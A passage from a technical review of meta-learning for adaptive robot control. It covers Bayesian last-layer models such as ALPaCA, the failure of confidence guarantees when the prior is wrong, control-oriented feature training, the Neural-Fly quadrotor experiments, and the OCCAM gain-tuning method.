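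Other groups have combined meta-learned Bayesian models with control barrier functions. A barrier function h(x) is positive at safe states and zero at the boundary, and the controller limits how fast h may fall as the robot approaches the boundary. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning*, consider Lew and colleagues' combination of Bayesian learning and reachability analysis rather complex. They learn only the unknown part of h's rate of change, which is a single number at each state, and use a pessimistic estimate of it. In simulated obstacle avoidance, this worked better than worst-case planning or Gaussian process (GP) models. Their problem statement bounds the probability that the state is safe, but doesn't require one bound for the whole run. *Bayesian Meta-Learning on Control Barrier Functions with Data from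 On-Board Sensors* (2023) applies ALPaCA to the barrier function itself, so the robot uses its own sensors to learn where the unsafe areas are.

### When the prior is wrong

All of these guarantees depend on what the model learned offline. In the slope example, if the firm prior (P_0 = 100) replaces the weak one, the confidence set after the same measurement runs from 0.93 to 1.10 and excludes the true slope of 1.3. It would take about 450 such measurements to bring the true slope back inside. This prior violates the theorem's assumption, so the guarantee doesn't apply, but the robot would still plan as if it were 90% safe.

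Lew and colleagues recommend testing a prior on held-out tasks and widening it if it is too narrow. For the free-flyer, with six state variables and δ = 0.1, the prior for each variable must contain the true weights in at least 99.2% of tasks. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 360 held-out tasks with no misses. A simulator can supply that many, but the result then holds for the simulator's payloads and friction, which may differ from the real ones.

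Accurate predictions also do not guarantee that a model will recognise unfamiliar tasks. *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning* (2022) compares three versions of a model trained on sine waves. All three learned nearly the same average function, but the one that did not learn how the values at different inputs vary together was worse at recognising unfamiliar tasks.

Research on other meta-learning methods also gives reason for caution. *PACOH* (2020) describes meta-overfitting, in which a prior fits the training tasks too closely and can make predictions on a new task worse than learning from scratch would. PACOH adds a second prior, over the possible priors, to penalise complicated ones. This improved calibration most where the tasks were similar. In *MARS* (2022), priors over a network's weights gave "grossly over-confident" uncertainty estimates, and learning a prior over functions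 gave the best calibration of the methods compared. ALPaCA's prior covers only the last layer, so its errors need not be as large, but its training maximises average likelihood, which does not ensure that the prior contains the truth in 99% of tasks. *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification* (2024) makes containment a constraint during training. A wide enough prior can usually satisfy this constraint, so the difficulty is keeping the intervals narrow enough to be useful.

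A wrong prior is also hard to notice during operation. Sinha and colleagues compared Bayesian regression with a method that keeps only the parameters consistent with every measurement so far. When they added a bias of 0.05 to the measurements, no consistent parameters remained after 13 measurements, while the Bayesian estimate barely got worse. They concluded that the Bayesian method is more practical. However, an empty set shows that an assumption has failed, while the Bayesian confidence set gives no such warning because it keeps shrinking whether or not the assumptions hold.

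The original ALPaCA paper identified part of this problem. The model uses what it learned on other tasks to draw conclusions about regions the robot hasn't visited, which the paper called undesirable for some safety applications. It proposed averaging the model's predictions with those of a GP, which stays uncertain about such regions, and giving the GP more weight when a statistical test indicates that the data lie far outside the training distribution. Neither Lew and colleagues nor Sinha and colleagues included such a test in their controllers. Lew and colleagues' theorem covers only tasks from the distribution that the prior describes, so a robot needs some way to detect when it is outside that distribution. The theorem therefore falls short of Pavone's stated goal of safety in unanticipated conditions.

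## 2021 onward: training the controller to track instead of to predict

ALPaCA and the controllers built on it train a model to predict well, then use its predictions to steer the robot. In 2021 Spencer Richards, Navid Azizan, Jean-Jacques Slotine and Pavone proposed training the controller to keep the robot close to its path. They started from the fact, noted earlier, that an adaptive controller can follow its path without learning the true parameters.

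Suppose the unknown force on a drone moving at velocity q̇ is 1 + 0.5q̇. The controller has the right features, 1 and q̇, but estimates their weights as 0.4 and 0.8. At a steady 2 metres per second, the true and estimated forces are both 2, so the controller cancels the force exactly and has no tracking error to correct. If the drone speeds up to 3 metres per second, the true force is 2.5 but the estimate is 2.8, so a tracking error appears and the controller adapts further. Richards and colleagues describe this as learning on a "need-to-know" basis, and argue that features trained to fit data as well as possible may therefore not be the best for control.

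### The controller and its guarantee

Their controller extends a design that Slotine and Weiping Li published in 1987 for robot arms. The robot obeys

H(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q) = τ + f(q, q̇),

where H describes its inertia, C the forces that arise from its own motion, g gravity, τ the force from the motors and f the unknown external force. Engineers know everything here except f. With q* as the target position, the controller computes

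s = (q̇ − q̇*) + Λ(q − q*)

v = q̇* − Λ(q − q*)

τ = Hv̇ + Cv + g − Ây − Ks

dÂ/dt = Γsyᵀ.

The quantity s combines the errors in velocity and position. When s is zero, the position error shrinks exponentially at a rate set by Λ. K sets how hard the motors push back against s, and Γ sets how fast the estimate Â changes. A weight in Â changes only while there is a tracking error and the weight's feature is nonzero.

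The proof that this works tracks a single number,

V = ½sᵀHs + ½tr[(Â − A)ᵀΓ⁻¹(Â − A)],

which adds the tracking error to the weighted parameter error. If f = Ay, substituting the controller into the equation of motion gives Hṡ + Cs = −Ks − (Â − A)y. Differentiating V then gives

dV/dt = −sᵀKs + ½sᵀ(dH/dt − 2C)s − sᵀ(Â − A)y + sᵀ(Â − A)y.

The second term is zero for mechanical systems when C is written in the standard way. The last term comes from the update rule, which Slotine and Li chose to cancel the term before it. This leaves dV/dt = −sᵀKs, so V falls whenever s is nonzero, and a standard argument then shows that s goes to zero. The parameter error does not have to go to zero, because V can settle at a nonzero value once the tracking error is gone.

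This holds only if the features can represent the unknown force exactly, with fixed weights. If f = Ay + d, where d is the part the features miss, the derivative becomes −sᵀKs + sᵀd. V can then rise while s is small, and Â can drift. A neural network will rarely match a real force exactly, so the guarantee does not hold as stated for the learned controller.

With the same controller, the model with the lowest prediction error may not give the best tracking. If the model for a 1 kg robot with Λ = 1 and K = 10 leaves out a 1-newton vibration at 50 cycles per second, the robot moves about a hundredth of a millimetre off its path. If the model leaves out a constant force of 0.1 newtons, the robot settles a centimetre off until adaptation corrects it. Yet the vibration adds 50 times as much to the mean squared prediction error as the constant force does.

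### Training in simulation

Training cannot use the real robot, because each adjustment of the features would need new flights. Richards and colleagues instead start from recordings made with any controller, even a poorly tuned one, provided the unknown condition stayed fixed during each recording:

1. Fit a separate neural network to each recorded trajectory, so that each network imitates the robot in one wind.
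2. Generate a set of reference paths. These need no recordings, so an engineer can include the paths the robot will actually have to fly.
3. Simulate the adaptive controller on every pairing of a network and a path, starting on the path with Â = 0.
4. Average the squared tracking error over all the simulations, with a small penalty on motor effort.
5. Backpropagate this average through the simulated flights, and adjust the features and the gains Λ, K and Γ together.

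With ten recordings, Richards and colleagues trained on seven networks and seven paths, for a total of 49 simulated flights of 5 seconds each, and kept the remaining networks and paths for validation. The method still depends on regression in step 1, so a bad set of networks would prepare the controller for the wrong winds. They argue that the networks need only capture roughly how the dynamics vary, since the controller learns to adapt to all of them.

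### Tests on simulated rotorcraft

The first test vehicle was a simulated rotorcraft that moves in a vertical plane and can push in every direction, so wind drag was a matched uncertainty. Training winds ranged from 0 to 6 metres per second and test winds from 0 to 10. The distributions differed by more than their ranges, since more than half of the test distribution lies above 4 metres per second, compared with less than 1% of the training distribution. The researchers trained on 2 to 50 trajectories, tested on 200 new paths, and repeated the training and testing with 10 random seeds.

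One baseline was a PID controller, which responds to the error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. With the gains used, it was mathematically identical to the adaptive controller with one constant feature, so the comparison isolates the value of learned features. The other, meta-ridge regression, trains features to predict well after a least-squares fit with a penalty on large weights. It resembles ALPaCA without the variance. The same adaptive controller used its features in flight, but the controller's update rule differs from the fit used in training.

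The PID controller generally had the largest error. The control-oriented features had the smallest error for every set of gains tested, though they used slightly more motor effort. Their error stayed nearly constant as the number of training trajectories rose from 2 to 50. The regression features did worse with few trajectories, but caught up with many trajectories and certain gains. The advantage of the control-oriented features is therefore clearest when data are scarce or the gains haven't been tuned. Tuning normally requires flights on the real robot, whereas this method learns its gains offline.

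Richards, Azizan and colleagues (2022), in *Control-oriented meta-learning*, repeated these tests with winds of up to 9 metres per second and added an underactuated vehicle, which has to tilt to move sideways, like an ordinary quadrotor. No universal controller exists for such vehicles, so the researchers extended the update rule to work with any controller that comes with a suitable function V̄ of the tracking error. The new rule is

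dÂ/dt = ΓBᵀ∇V̄yᵀ,

where B describes how the motor commands affect the state. They prove that V̄ plus the parameter error then changes exactly as V̄ would if there were no disturbance. An engineer can therefore design the controller first and add adaptation afterwards. The proof again needs exact features and a matched force. In the tests, a small part of the drag was deliberately unmatched, so the results go beyond what the proof covers.

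To separate the benefits of the learned parts, they compared five versions of the underactuated controller:

| Adaptation | Features | Gains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | Initial | Reference case |
| No | None | Learned | Better than the reference case |
| Yes | Regression | Initial | Can track poorly |
| Yes | Regression | Learned | Better than the versions above |
| Yes | Control-oriented | Learned | Best |

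The last two rows differ only in their features, which supports the case for control-oriented training. But the learned gains were trained with the control-oriented features, so part of the difference may come from the gains suiting those features better. In another run, the wind rose to 8 metres per second while the vehicle flew two loops. With the full method, the wind pushed the vehicle slightly off the path and it recovered, while with the other versions it strayed much further.

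All of these tests were simulations. Unlike ALPaCA, the control-oriented method produces a single estimate, Â, with no posterior, so a planner cannot build a confidence set from it as Lew and colleagues did. The controller also cannot enforce obstacle or motor limits, and Richards and colleagues leave training with constraints to future work.

### Neural-Fly

The strongest case for regression comes from real flights at Caltech. In *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022) flew a 2.6 kg quadrotor for two minutes in each of six steady winds, from 0 to 6.1 metres per second. They used these 12 minutes of data to train features to predict the aerodynamic force, fitting the last layer for each wind by least squares.

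A drone leans into the wind, so a network can infer the wind from the drone's tilt in the data and store each wind's effect in the features. The weights would then have nothing to adapt to. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second network to predict the wind from the features, and penalised the features whenever its predictions were accurate.

In flight, Neural-Fly estimates the force as φâ, where φ is now a matrix of features and â a list of weights. It updates the weights by

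dâ/dt = −λâ − ΣφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − f_meas) + Σφᵀs,

where f_meas is the measured force and R the assumed size of the measurement noise. The matrix Σ resembles the inverse precision P⁻¹ in Bayesian regression. The first term pulls the weights back towards zero, which prevents the drift described above. The second corrects the prediction error, and the third corrects the tracking error as Slotine and Li's rule does. Without the third term this is a Kalman filter, which is Bayesian regression for weights that change over time. Neural-Fly thus trains its features for prediction but adapts them partly for control.

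The drone then flew six laps of a figure-eight 2.5 metres wide in each wind. The table gives the mean position error in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s | Varying, 6.1–10.9 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback with an integral term | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| L1 adaptive control | 4.2 | 5.2 | 11.1 | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| INDI (estimates the force from measured acceleration) | 6.3 | 5.9 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
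| Neural-Fly's update with constant features | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly, features from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Neural-Fly had the smallest error in every wind, including winds twice as fast as any in its training data. Its lead over INDI shrank from 54% with no wind to 14% at 12.1 metres per second. Features trained on a smaller drone worked almost as well, which suggests that they captured something general about drag. The drone, which is 85 cm across, also flew through gates 110 cm wide. Outdoors, with GPS and a breeze of up to 4.9 metres per second, the mean error was 7.5 cm. The controller ran on a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer.

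Neural-Fly's stability theorem also holds under a weaker assumption, because the features need not represent the force exactly. The tracking error converges exponentially to a region whose size grows with the part of the force the features miss, the measurement noise and how fast the wind changes. The damping term adds an error proportional to λ and the size of the true weights.

O'Connell and colleagues criticise an earlier method for relying on a simulated planar rotorcraft, without experiments or analysis of stability or robustness. The description fits the 2021 paper by Richards and colleagues, although that paper cites the tracking guarantee for exact features. Neither group's tests settle which training goal is better. Richards and colleagues modelled their regression baseline on the Caltech group's first method, from 2021, but used a simpler update rule and no direct force measurements.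 The Caltech group later called that first method's features ineffective. The Neural-Fly flights did not include a controller trained for tracking.

### When good prediction is enough

In *Meta-Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, Shi, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2021), from the same group, study a robot that passes through a series of conditions, adapting a few weights at every time step and updating the shared features only between conditions. They prove that if feedback already stabilises the robot, the average control error is at most a constant times the root mean square error in cancelling the unknown force. Accurate prediction is therefore sufficient for good control, which is consistent with Richards and colleagues' point that it isn't necessary. The theorem also concerns prediction errors along the path the robot actually takes, while regression training minimises errors on recordings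 made with another controller.

For simple models, the bound has the form

average control error ≤ c√(W² + a/√N + b/√T),

where W is the largest possible noise and a, b and c are constants. More conditions reduce the second term, so experience in earlier winds improves control in later ones. For a conventional controller that adapts everything at every step, the corresponding bound depends on T but does not improve with N.

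The result assumes a matched force, bounded noise and a model that can represent the force exactly. The training loss must also be convex in the parameters, or convex in each of two groups of parameters when the other is fixed. In the second case, the robot must learn the true value of each condition, such as the wind speed, after that condition ends. Neural-network features do not satisfy these assumptions, but they worked best in simulation. On a pendulum whose wind changed every two seconds, the average error was 0.311 with fixed random features, 0.093 with a neural network and 0.034 with a controller given the exact force. *Unified Meta-Representation and Feedback Calibration for General Disturbance Estimation* cited the theory in January 2026.

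### Learning the update rule

Richards and colleagues learned the features and the gains but kept the form of the update rule fixed. Tang, Sun and Azizan (2024) learned the form as well, in *Meta-Learning for Adaptive Control with Automated Mirror Descent*. Many different weights can cancel the force along one path, as in the example of the drone at 2 metres per second, and the usual rule settles on those closest to the starting estimate in ordinary distance. Tang and colleagues replaced the squared parameter error in V with a more general measure based on Σ|a_i|^p. The usual rule has p = 2, and training gave p = 2.2.

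On the simulated planar rotorcraft, this small change reduced the reported tracking error by 44% at 2 metres per second and by 74% at 10, well outside the training range. The measure is labelled a root mean square, but the printed formula has no square root. If the figures are mean squares, root-mean-square error fell by 25% and 49%. The comparison uses one double-loop path and gives no spread across training runs, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from p.

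Tang and colleagues also bound the tracking error when the features are imperfect. In one dimension, the bound is the largest force error divided by KΛ. For the 1 kg robot with K = 10 and Λ = 1, force errors of up to 0.5 newtons could leave it 5 cm off its path. Tang and colleagues leave protections such as Neural-Fly's damping term to future work.

### Predicting the controller's performance

Sanghvi, Folk and Taylor (2024), in *OCCAM*, combine a control objective with a Bayesian last layer like ALPaCA's. Their model predicts measures of a controller's performance under given gains, such as tracking error and motor effort over the next few seconds. The robot tries the gains with the best predicted score, adjusted for uncertainty, then measures its performance and updates the last-layer weights with a Kalman filter. The method needs no formula for the controller and no matched force, so it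 can also tune a neural-network walking policy. It keeps a posterior, but training scores only the average prediction and, unlike ALPaCA's, does not directly reward a realistic variance.

In simulations of a race car, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot under conditions outside the training range, OCCAM achieved a higher average reward than expert-tuned gains. It also reduced the quadrotor's crash rate from 33.8% to 26.3%, but the race car's rose from 8% to 13.4% because the method has to try gains whose performance is still uncertain.

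OCCAM's experiments are also relevant to policies that adapt without an explicit update rule. Such a policy feeds the robot's recent states and commands into a network, which infers the conditions from them. Sanghvi and colleagues imitated this by freezing OCCAM's last-layer weights, so that it could detect changes in conditions only from its input history. The frozen version did about as well as the full method within the training range, but outside that range it crashed in 37.3% of the race-car tests. On a simulated quadrotor in wind, which neither version had encountered in training, its tracking error was 30 cm, compared with less than 7 cm for the full method. These results are indirect evidence about large policies, which train on far more varied data than this small network did.

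Sanghvi and colleagues then tested OCCAM on a real Crazyflie, a palm-sized quadrotor, after training it only in simulation. OCCAM chose new gains every three seconds and ran on a laptop without a graphics card. On an elliptical path, it tracked better than the expert-tuned gains and about as well as L1 adaptive control. When the researchers added a 5-gram weight, about a fifth of the drone's mass, OCCAM's height error was 54% lower than with the expert-tuned gains and 17% lower than with L1 control.
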